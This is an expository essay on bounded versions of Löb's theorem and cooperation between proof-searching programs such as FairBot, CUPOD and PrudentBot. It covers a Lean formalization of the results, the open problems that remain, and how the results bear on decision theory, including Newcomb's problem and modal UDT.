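The theorem needs one condition that Critch's statement leaves out. T must be able to prove the comparisons in steps 4, 5 and 8, because the argument is carried out within T for all k at once. If the comparisons are true but T cannot prove them, the theorem can fail. Suppose a program computes t(k) by checking all proofs of at most k symbols, returning 0 if one of them ends in a contradiction and k otherwise. If T is consistent, t(k) is always k, which grows fast enough when checking costs are moderate. Let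 P(k) be "no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". T proves □ₜP(k) → P(k) for every k, because if P(k) is false then t(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem would then imply that T proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The example does not meet the missing condition, because T cannot prove that this program always returns k. For ordinary formulas such as t(k) = k, and a checking cost that T can bound, T can easily prove the comparisons.

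### Two FairBots with the same budget

Let P(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself". If a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols exists, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. T can read this from the code for all k at once, so it proves

□ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k.

This is the theorem's assumption with t(k) = k. T therefore proves that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy for every k greater than k̂. If T is sound, both copies do cooperate. They cooperate only if they find a proof, so a proof of at most k symbols must exist.

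If T is sound, FairBotₖ is unexploitable at every budget, because a proof's reliability doesn't depend on its length. A small budget only makes the program miss chances to cooperate. The journal version of the paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the theorem as applying to systems such as theorem provers and software that verifies other software.

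In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) doubted that the result was useful for real programs. The axioms of PA cannot rule out *non-standard models*, which contain all the ordinary numbers and also others larger than all of them. If k̂ were one of these extra numbers, no real program could have a budget above it, and two FairBots would run out of time before finding the proof.

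Critch's theorem states, from outside T, that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which T has a finite proof about all larger k. The objection wrongly assumes that T itself must prove that such a threshold exists. A program that searches through finite texts will reach T's proof about all larger k, whatever models the axioms have.

### Cooperation between differently written programs

When two programs have different budgets, the one with the smaller budget may be unable even to state that its opponent cooperates. For example, if a program with a budget of 1,000 symbols meets a FairBotₙ whose n has a million digits, it can't state this if it has to write n out. Critch therefore gives each program an additional allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code.

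|X| is the length of program X's code, and G is an increasing function that is never negative. A family of programs A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is *G-fair* if T proves that Aₖ cooperates with X whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols that X cooperates with Aₖ. FairBot is G-fair if it searches all proofs of up to k + G(|X|) symbols.

Critch proved that any two G-fair families cooperate once both budgets are large enough, provided G grows fast enough. Let t(k) grow faster than e(c log k) for every constant c, but more slowly than k. Then G grows fast enough if G(n) is always greater than 6t(2ⁿ). If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, t(k) can be (log k)² and G(n) can be 7n². An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code then adds 7 million symbols to the budget.

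The proof applies the bounded theorem to the sentence P(k), "for all m and n greater than k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose P(k) has a proof of at most t(k) symbols. Inserting particular values of m and n gives a proof that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate. Critch calculates that its length is at most 4t(k) + 2 log m + log n plus a constant.
2. Aₘ can use proofs of up to m + G(|Bₙ|) symbols. The code of Bₙ has to contain n, so |Bₙ| is greater than log n and G(|Bₙ|) is greater than 6t(n).
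3. When m and n are large, m covers 2 log m and the constant, while 6t(n) covers 4t(k) and log n. The proof from step 1 therefore fits the budget of Aₘ, and Aₘ cooperates.
4. The same reasoning with the two programs exchanged shows that Bₙ cooperates. T therefore proves □ₜP(k) → P(k) for every large k, and the theorem applies.

The two programs can have different budgets and need not share any code. A program meets the criterion if a proof of its opponent's cooperation is enough for it to cooperate. It may also cooperate in other cases, so CooperateBot is G-fair even though it can be exploited. PrudentBot does not meet the criterion, because it also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot.

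### The proof in Lean

Critch argued, without proving it, that the computation needed to check a proof in real theorem provers should be roughly proportional to the proof's length, because most of the work is comparing strings of symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell made this an explicit assumption in 2022.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a theorem about a specific system. Their system is PA with two constants for the two moves. It writes numbers in binary and uses no abbreviations. A proof is a tree, and its length is the total number of symbols in all its steps, counting repeated expressions each time. They proved that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16.

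This bound is much weaker than one proportional to n, but it is enough. The argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k when k is large enough. Critch's 2016 theorem already allowed for such a bound, since its condition on t does not require proportionality.

Duclaux and colleagues state the bounded theorem with t(k) = k, so the missing condition on t does not affect their version. They use it to prove that two copies of FairBotₖ, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for every sufficiently large k. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long. The first 23,000 lines prove cooperation assuming a bound on the work required for checking, and another 96,000 establish that bound. Most of the rest covers matches between other programs, including programs with only partial information about their opponents.

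The authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months. Lean checks every step no matter who wrote it, and the proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A reader can check whether the theorems mean what the paper says without reading all 159,000 lines, because the results rest on ten definitions, including those of proof length, the bounded box and what it means for a program to make a move, and on an existing Lean library for logic.

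An earlier Lean formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs. It includes handwritten, machine-checked proofs of all 45 outcomes, and an automated pipeline then reproved 40 of them.

Neither of these projects makes FairBotₖ practical to run. Duclaux and colleagues work out its moves by proving theorems about the search, because checking every text of up to k symbols would take far too long.

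### How large the budget must be

Nobody has calculated the budget at which two FairBots begin to cooperate. The Lean proof shows that a threshold exists but does not compute it, partly because Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem. That theorem establishes that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof, but it does not give the proof's length.

The bound of degree 16 would give a very large threshold. Even without any constants, (log k)¹⁶ is greater than k for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². An argument that relies on this bound therefore cannot show that FairBots with smaller budgets cooperate. They may still cooperate, since the bound is only an upper limit on the work needed for checking, and shorter proofs may exist.

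The first open problem in Levine's September 2026 survey is how long the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem has to be. Suppose T proves □P → P in k symbols, where □P means that T has a proof of P of any length. By Löb's theorem, T also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest function F such that T always has a proof of P with at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of the sentence P. He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would let the argument show how much proof search is enough, rather than only that some amount is.

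Most lines in the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem add little to its length. The bulk of the length seems to come from the several lines that require T to prove that an earlier proof exists. If the length these lines add is polynomial, F should be polynomial as well. It is harder to find the constants and to show that no smaller function would do.

Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBotₖ in a particular system. He would first establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem needs and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". "Internal domination" presumably refers to the condition missing from Critch's statement, that T must itself prove that one length eventually exceeds another. Levine does not say how the cooperation argument was repaired.

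The 2016 proof for differently written programs has at least two gaps. Step 3 needs t(k) ≤ t(n) whenever k < n, but Critch never requires t to be nondecreasing. Step 1 uses a rule for substituting particular numbers into a general proof. Critch states this rule as a way to get one theorem of T from another, but the step needs T itself to prove the corresponding implication, for proofs whose length varies with k. Both gaps look easy to close, the first by adding the condition on t and the second by proving the stronger form of the rule. Neither affects the Lean proof that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate.

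The programs in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* might need a smaller proof-search budget, because Payor's lemma doesn't need the third law of the box, whose bounded form accounts for most of the Lean code. But those programs look for a proof of □P → P, and FairBotₖ doesn't.

Levine suggests starting with a computation instead of a general theorem. Someone could write two specific programs that search for proofs in a weak system, run them with increasing budgets, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs would show how quickly this k grows with the length of the programs' descriptions, and whether the growth looks polynomial.

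## Matches between bounded programs

The bounded Löb theorem settles matches such as FairBotₖ against its copy, where finding a proof of cooperation brings the cooperation about. It does not help when a program's move depends on another program's failure to find a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell ran into this difficulty with some very simple programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, and they listed several matches as open problems. Each of their four main programs searches for proofs of at most k symbols:

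- *DUPOC* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBotₖ under another name.
- *CUPOD* ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.
- *CIMCIC* ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
- *DIMCID* ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

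In the matches below, both programs have the same budget k.

### Why two copies of CUPOD defect

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBotₖ. CUPOD cooperates when it cannot predict what its opponent will do. If its proof system is sound, it also never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects.

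Two CUPODs defect against each other by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, with cooperation and defection swapped. If a proof of at most k symbols shows that the copies defect, both find it and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof therefore exists for every large enough k. Most of the people Critch asked about two FairBots expected both searches to end without finding a proof, and the same expectation about two CUPODs would lead to the wrong prediction that they cooperate.

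A small budget is more dangerous for CUPOD than for FairBotₖ, which never cooperates with a defector, whatever k is. With a budget of 10 symbols, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot, because even proving that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 symbols. With a budget of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

The 2022 paper also treats these programs as models of human institutions. Two organizations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may predict that the other will defect, and so defect itself. The paper therefore suggests that institutions adopt policies like FairBot's before becoming more transparent.

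Institutions rarely have formal proofs about each other, but the result does not require certainty about the opponent's move. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and defects otherwise. When k is large, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 for q = 0.9.

### Why DIMCID always defects

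CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with FairBotₖ when k is large. A proof that both players cooperate needs only a few more lines to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so the bounded Löb theorem applies again. With an unlimited search, CIMCIC's rule is P ↔ □(P → Q), which reduces to FairBot's rule, as Slepnev's and Payor's rules do.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects against any opponent once k is large enough. It was supposed to defect only against opponents that would otherwise exploit it, and a worked example in the 2022 paper wrongly has it cooperating with CooperateBot.

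1. DIMCID defects if it proves "if not P, then Q", which is logically equivalent to "P or Q".
2. A proof of P becomes a proof of "P or Q" with a little more text, whatever Q is.
3. A short enough proof of P would therefore make DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists when k is large.

Against CooperateBot, the sentence "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true only because DIMCID does not cooperate. As with Slepnev's rule, the logical "if" does not describe what the opponent would have done had the agent acted differently.

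CIMCIC cannot make the same mistake if its proof system is sound. A proof that it defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so finding the proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. DIMCID defects when it finds a proof that it defects, so that proof's conclusion is true.

This answers another of the open questions, how FairBotₖ plays against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so FairBotₖ finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and therefore defects too.

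### Exchanging the two actions

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that FairBotₖ defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The level procedure gives this result when the search is unlimited. FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects at level 0, but from level 1 on, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

For limited searches, the outcome may depend on how the proof system represents the two moves. Each program is the other with the moves exchanged, so if the proof system treated the moves alike, the programs would make opposite moves. FairBotₖ would be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. But if the system writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one move may be longer than the matching proof about the other. One program's search could then succeed within k symbols while the other's failed.

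In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues repaired the argument by choosing a proof system that treats the moves alike. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. It includes this axiom in both orders, so exchanging the constants turns one version into the other.

1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA do not contain them and stay the same, the added axiom turns into its other version, and the rules of logic apply as before. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly the same number of symbols.
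2. Exchange the two moves throughout FairBotₖ's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD with budget k.
3. FairBotₖ looks for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with FairBotₖ", and CUPOD looks for a proof of "FairBotₖ defects against CUPOD". Exchanging the moves turns each sentence into the other. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBotₖ would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But FairBotₖ would then have proved that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
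5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. FairBotₖ defects and gets 3 points, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

A sentence about a program normally contains the program's code number, which would stay the same when the constants are exchanged in step 3. The proof therefore uses an expression containing both constants to refer to each program. With the constants in one order, the expression gives the code number of FairBotₖ, and in the other order it gives that of CUPOD.

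The argument holds for every k and does not use Löb's theorem. It also shows that any program and its mirror image make opposite moves. CIMCIC's mirror image is DIMDID, not DIMCID. DIMDID defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects". Since the two make opposite moves and CIMCIC is unexploitable, CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates. In a proof system that represents the two moves differently, step 1 can fail, and these matches would need another argument.

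The table shows the results for large k, with the row program's move first. DIMCID and CIMCIC defect against each other because DIMCID always defects and CIMCIC is unexploitable.

| | FairBotₖ | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBotₖ** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPOD** | C, D | D, D | undecided | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | undecided | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

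### Proving that a search will fail

The undecided match is an example of a more general problem, which is easier to see with a program called CupodTrollBot. It defects if it proves, within k symbols, that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's with budget k, and otherwise it cooperates. Its search fails against FairBotₖ, so it cooperates. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove, also within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

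The system can prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols and confirming that none is the proof CupodTrollBot is searching for. But that proof is far longer than k symbols, so FairBotₖ needs a shorter one.

For some searches, no proof that the search fails fits within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. AntiBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

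- If AntiBot found the proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects.
- "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true. If this sentence had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot would have found it. Every proof of the sentence is therefore longer than k symbols.

AntiBot was designed to produce this result, so it does not show that the failure of CupodTrollBot's search is equally hard to prove. That difficulty depends on how hard it is to prove consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few lines, so a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails is, with small adjustments, a proof of Con(n) for some n close to k. If FairBotₖ found the proof it needs, the system would prove this Con(n) in about n symbols.

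### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, since that takes only a finite check. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) traces the question of how long these proofs must be to Harvey Friedman in 1979. Friedman showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0.

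The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument, using a sentence that asserts that it has no proof of at most n symbols. The sentence is true, so every proof of it is longer than n symbols. There is a short proof of the sentence from a statement of bounded consistency, so that statement cannot have a very short proof either.

The value of ε depends on how many symbols it takes to verify a given proof in the theory. Pudlák's chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* gives a general lemma relating the two. If verifying a proof of n symbols takes about n¹⁶ symbols, as in the bound from the Lean project, the lemma gives a lower limit of roughly the sixteenth root of n. For n = 10³², that is only about 100 symbols.

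Pudlák also proved an upper limit in 1986: PA can prove Con(n) in a number of symbols that is polynomial in n, far fewer than checking every text would take. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof of at most n symbols contains only such sentences. PA can therefore show that every line of the proof is true, so no line is a contradiction. For certain theories with finitely many axioms and a rule that lets proofs introduce names for objects, *The Lengths of Proofs* gives an upper limit proportional to n.

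These limits do not determine what FairBotₖ does, because it needs a proof of about k symbols, and even one of 2k symbols would be too long. Its behavior could therefore differ between proof systems that logicians would treat as interchangeable for most other purposes.

### PrudentBot with a proof budget

The behavior of a PrudentBot with a limited search depends on the same question. Duclaux and colleagues defined a version in which the cooperation check and the DefectBot check use the same proof system, each with a budget of k symbols.

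Like the original, the bounded PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. To cooperate with FairBotₖ, it has to prove that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. FairBotₖ defects only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, so PrudentBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search with budget k fails. It needs the same kind of proof to cooperate with a copy of itself.

| PrudentBot's opponent | If the proofs do not fit the budget | If they fit |
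|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| FairBotₖ | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |

If the proofs do not fit, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs tested, including itself. Likewise, the unlimited version that runs both checks in PA never cooperates with any modal agent. If the proofs fit, PrudentBot regains the cooperation it was designed for but loses its 3 points against CUPOD, which can then prove that PrudentBot will defect.

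So a bounded PrudentBot exists, but nobody knows whether it does what made the original interesting.

The original avoids the problem by running its DefectBot check in PA+1, a step with no direct counterpart here. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search for a proof of a false sentence fails, so the original needs the added axiom. When the search is limited, the system can already prove that it fails, and the only difficulty is the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that a bounded program has no stronger system to move to and can only use a larger budget.

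Giving only the DefectBot check a larger budget might work. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that some fixed power of k symbols would be enough to prove that a search with budget k fails. But the cooperation check would still have to prove, within k symbols, that the longer search succeeds.

A designer could also add the consistency axiom to the system used for the DefectBot check. As Pudlák points out, Con(n) then follows by substituting n into the axiom, which takes about log n symbols. This would make it easy to show that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, but it would make the new PrudentBot harder to predict. To prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, the original system would need to show that the stronger system has no short contradiction. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectured that proofs of this kind cannot have polynomial length. Pudlák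 notes that results of this type would also prove P ≠ NP, so confirming the conjecture would be very hard.

### Which matches and problems remain open

The main results table in the Lean project covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of them. The table includes DIMDID but not DIMCID or PrudentBot, whose matches they list separately.

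In each of the other nine pairs, one player is FairBotₖ or CIMCIC, and its move depends on whether it can prove within its budget that some search fails. Lean has checked the outcome in each case. If no such proof fits the budget, all nine outcomes match those of unlimited searches, because PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails.

The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC is the most complicated of the nine. If CIMCIC proves that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate. If CIMCIC finds no such proof but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither proof search succeeds, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The new result is that either search can succeed only if the proof system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction.

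The table lists all ten open problems from the 2022 paper, with the progress that the Lean project made on them.

| | Problem | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without a self-referring sentence | None |
| 2 | Find when a population containing FairBots comes to consist only of programs that reward provable cooperation | Simulations |
| 3 | FairBotₖ against CUPOD | FairBotₖ defects, CUPOD cooperates |
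| 4 | Run two FairBots on an ordinary computer, using a faster proof search | None |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Depends on bounded consistency |
| 6 | FairBotₖ against DIMCID | Both defect |
| 7 | Extend provability logic to keep track of proof lengths | None |
| 8 | Make the workshop's match-solving software report the budgets needed | None |
| 9 | Define a bounded PrudentBot | Defined, but its main matches depend on bounded consistency |
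| 10 | Design a program for a game with a third, more harmful move | None |

The tenth problem involves a similar obstacle. The third move, "encroach", is even more tempting than defection and does more damage. A sensible program would first look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it found neither. Its second search matters only if the first fails, so an opponent may need to prove that the first search fails before it can predict what the program will do.

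On the second problem, the simulations in which every population reached full cooperation assumed that proofs of failure do not fit within the budget. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that these proofs do fit, 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the run.

The share of fully cooperative populations also depends on which programs are included. Under the original assumption, adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against FairBotₖ reduced that share to 97.5%. The second program cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over FairBotₖ. Adding CIMCIC and DIMDID brought the share back to 100%. CIMCIC cooperates with FairBotₖ but has different code, so the program that defects against FairBotₖ does not defect against CIMCIC.

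## What the results were taken to show about decision theory

Barasz and colleagues saw cooperation between programs as evidence about how rational agents should make decisions, which is a larger claim than any of their theorems. The argument begins with a comparison to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper. In Aaronson's short version, from *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a predictor who has never been wrong puts two boxes on a table. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may open the second box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put the million in the second box if it expected the player to open only that one, and has left it empty otherwise.

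*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the theory recommends opening both, which yields $1,000 more either way. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by how well things will probably go given that the player has taken it. It recommends opening one box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma:

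| Newcomb's problem | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open both, million present | $1,001,000 | Defect against a cooperator | 3 |
| Open one, million present | $1,000,000 | Both cooperate | 2 |
| Open both, million absent | $1,000 | Both defect | 0 |
| Open one, million absent | $0 | Cooperate with a defector | −1 |

FairBot resembles the predictor, since it cooperates only if it predicts that its opponent will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues write that philosophical alternatives to both causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work.

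### The argument from similar reasoners to provable cooperation

Their argument has four steps.

1. *Similar reasoners have a case for cooperating.* This is Rapoport's argument, which Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". Hofstadter thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar mental abilities.
2. *Prediction can take the place of similarity.* Barasz and colleagues considered Hofstadter's claim controversial, so they assumed that each player can to some extent predict the other's move. Visible source code makes this possible.
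3. *Provability gives a meaning to the question "What would they do if I did this?"* An agent can look for proofs of statements that connect its own move with its opponent's.
4. *Cooperation follows.* By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them, and neither can be exploited.

The authors concluded that their theorems support some of the intuitions behind superrationality.

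The third step is the weakest. FairBot never checks what its opponent would do if FairBot defected, and PrudentBot's DefectBot check tests how the opponent plays in a different match. These provability tests therefore replace the question about hypothetical moves with easier questions, which works only for some opponents.

Barasz and colleagues also asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered "no, not yet". The setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might take too long to carry out. They took the theorems to show that a decision theory without the usual failures on such problems is possible, but not that it is practical. One participant in the online discussion of the preprint compared the one-shot game to frictionless motion in physics, a simple case for developing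 a theory.

### The classical game theorist's objection

A classical game theorist can accept every theorem in the paper and still hold that rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. People who submit programs are playing a different game, in which a pair of FairBots is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Causal decision theory can explain why a person would submit FairBot, because submitting it causes the other program to cooperate.

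Oesterheld also presents program equilibrium as a concept of ordinary game theory in episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research.

One reply is that classical theory allows cooperation without recommending it. A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, as is a pair of CliqueBots. LaVictoire and colleagues wanted agents that could decide for themselves which others to cooperate with, and a list of equilibria does not describe how such an agent should reason.

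Another reply is that a human programmer chooses before the match, but an AI whose code is already visible may have to choose during it. Suppose such an AI follows causal decision theory when it meets FairBot. Its move has no causal effect on FairBot's, so it defects. FairBot finds no proof that the AI will cooperate, so it defects too. The AI gets 0 points, whereas a second FairBot in its place would have got 2.

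The objector can answer that agents sometimes profit from being irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay about a later decision theory from MIRI, gives the example of a man whose blackmailer threatens to reveal an affair. Exposing the blackmailer would hurt them both, and the man would lose less by paying. She makes the threat because she knows this. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. He would be better off as that kind of person, but it does not follow that exposing her is rational once she has made the threat. Likewise, the 2 points that FairBot earns may show only that it is a good program to be.

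For agents with visible code, the two questions are hard to separate, since the code of an agent that would pay reveals this to the blackmailer. *superrationality in arbitrary games* describes an equilibrium that can arise either among transparent agents that follow causal decision theory and have a limited ability to rewrite themselves, or among agents that never rewrite themselves but reason about what would follow logically from their choices. If both kinds of agent behave alike, matches between programs cannot settle which reasons correctly. The results of the 2013 workshop are compatible with either view.

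### Defaults and payoffs

Rapoport argues from the payoffs that the players should cooperate, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The proof that two FairBots cooperate does not use the payoffs. It depends on which move requires a proof, and the same argument shows that two CUPODs defect, although their players have the same preferences. The theorem is therefore hard to see as a formal version of Rapoport's reasoning.

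Defection is the safer default, as FairBotₖ's match with CUPOD shows. But this consideration belongs to the programmer and appears nowhere in FairBot's code.

FairBot does not maximize anything. If mutual defection gave each player 2 points and mutual cooperation gave 0, two FairBots would still cooperate. FairBot's programmer has already solved the decision problem and written the answer into its code. A decision theory should be able to work out the answer itself from a description of the problem, including its payoffs.

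### Updateless decision theory in provability logic

The most developed attempt at this used *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which grew out of online work by Wei Dai, Yudkowsky, Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov. An agent that follows UDT treats its decision as the output of a program. It works out what would follow if the program returned each possible answer, including the effects on anyone who has predicted that answer. The theory is called updateless because the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in advance and does not revise them after making an observation. This doesn't matter in the examples below, where the agent observes nothing.

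According to MIRI, the September 2013 workshop made some progress on formalizing UDT, extended the work on Löbian cooperation and produced new toy problems, including one called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. Slepnev and Nesov already had a formal model of UDT, which Slepnev had described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In this model, the world is a program that can run the agent to find out what it does. The agent can't also run the world without starting an endless regress, so it looks for proofs about the world's code.

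In 2014 Slepnev restated the idea in provability logic. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* begins from the fact that one sentence of arithmetic cannot cause another to be true. Slepnev wanted a substitute for causation that would work even there. Suppose a sentence A stands for an agent's action and O for the outcome it wants, and let

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts if it can prove that acting would bring about the outcome. If O is A, the solution is ⊤, so the agent acts and O is true. If O is ¬A, the solution is □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent, so the agent does not act and O is again true. Fallenstein commented on Slepnev's post that the restatement makes it possible to compare UDT and modal agents in one framework.

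The general version, *modal UDT*, handles any finite number of actions and outcomes:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. For each action, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Take the first action that passes.
3. If no action passes, repeat the check with the next-best outcome.
4. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take the first action on the list.

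In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the second box if the program opens only that box. PA can then prove from the code that opening one box yields $1,000,000 and opening both yields $1,000. If the agent considers opening both boxes first, it makes these searches:

- *"If I open both, I get $1,001,000."* Nobody can get this amount, so the sentence is equivalent to "I open one box".
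- *"If I open one, I get $1,001,000."* For the same reason, this is equivalent to "I open both".
- *"If I open both, I get $1,000,000."* This is impossible too, so the sentence is again equivalent to "I open one box".
- *"If I open one, I get $1,000,000."* PA proves this from the code.

The level procedure for modal agents gives the result.

| Level | First search to succeed | Action |
|---|---|---|
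| 0 | Opening both yields $1,001,000 | Open both |
| 1 | Opening one yields $1,001,000 | Open one |
| 2 and higher | Opening one yields $1,000,000 | Open one |

At level 0, every search succeeds. At level 1, the agent has opened both boxes at every lower level, so "I open both" counts as provable. From level 2 on, the agent's moves at lower levels differ, and only the correct statement about the million is still provable. The agent opens one box and gets $1,000,000.

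The same calculation shows that modal UDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, if it considers defection first. PA proves that the copies make the same move, so the payoffs 3 and −1 are impossible, as $1,001,000 and $0 are in Newcomb's problem. The agent cooperates because it ranks the payoff for mutual cooperation above that for mutual defection, and it would defect if the ranking were reversed. This answers the complaint about FairBot and comes much closer to Rapoport's argument.

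### Misleading proofs about actions not taken

Reasoning by proof can lead an agent to reject a good action. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes a world where the agent gets 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that assigns a payoff to each action, then takes the action with the higher assigned payoff. The first assignment it checks is the sentence M, "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

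1. If PA proves M, the agent takes the 5.
2. The first half of M is then true, because taking the 5 does yield 5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and a logical "if" with a false condition is true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □M → M. By Löb's theorem, it proves M.

The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Everything it has proved is true, but M is true only because the agent acts on it, and M gives no information about what the agent would have received by taking the 10. This self-fulfilling mistake results from Löb's theorem, which is also why two FairBots cooperate.

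In 2011, proof-based versions of UDT used a precaution called the *chicken rule*. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. A sound theory therefore cannot contain such a proof. In the example, PA also proves from the code that taking the 10 yields 10. Combined with M, this would give a proof that the agent does not take the 10, so the rule prevents M from being provable.

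Modal UDT needs no separate chicken rule. When it finds a proof that an action would lead to some outcome, it uses the proof only to take that action, never to reject it. Taking the action makes the "if" part of the proven statement true, so the outcome follows as long as the theory is sound. In Newcomb's problem, the searches for impossible payoffs also have the effect of the chicken rule, because the agent would open both boxes if PA proved that it would open only one.

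### Where modal UDT succeeds and where it fails

Fallenstein's optimality theorem is about how modal UDT performs on provably *fair* problems, where only the agent's action affects the outcome. Fallenstein proved the first version in November 2014. Earlier that year, Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Soares had proved an optimality theorem for limited proof searches.

In a fair problem each action has one true outcome, although PA may be unable to prove which. With these facts added to PA as axioms, modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. It cannot choose an inferior action first, because it would need a proof that the action leads to an outcome at least as good. It would then take the action and, since the new axioms are true, get that outcome, so the action would not be inferior. Adding a sufficiently strong consistency axiom instead also works, so nobody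 has to list the outcomes.

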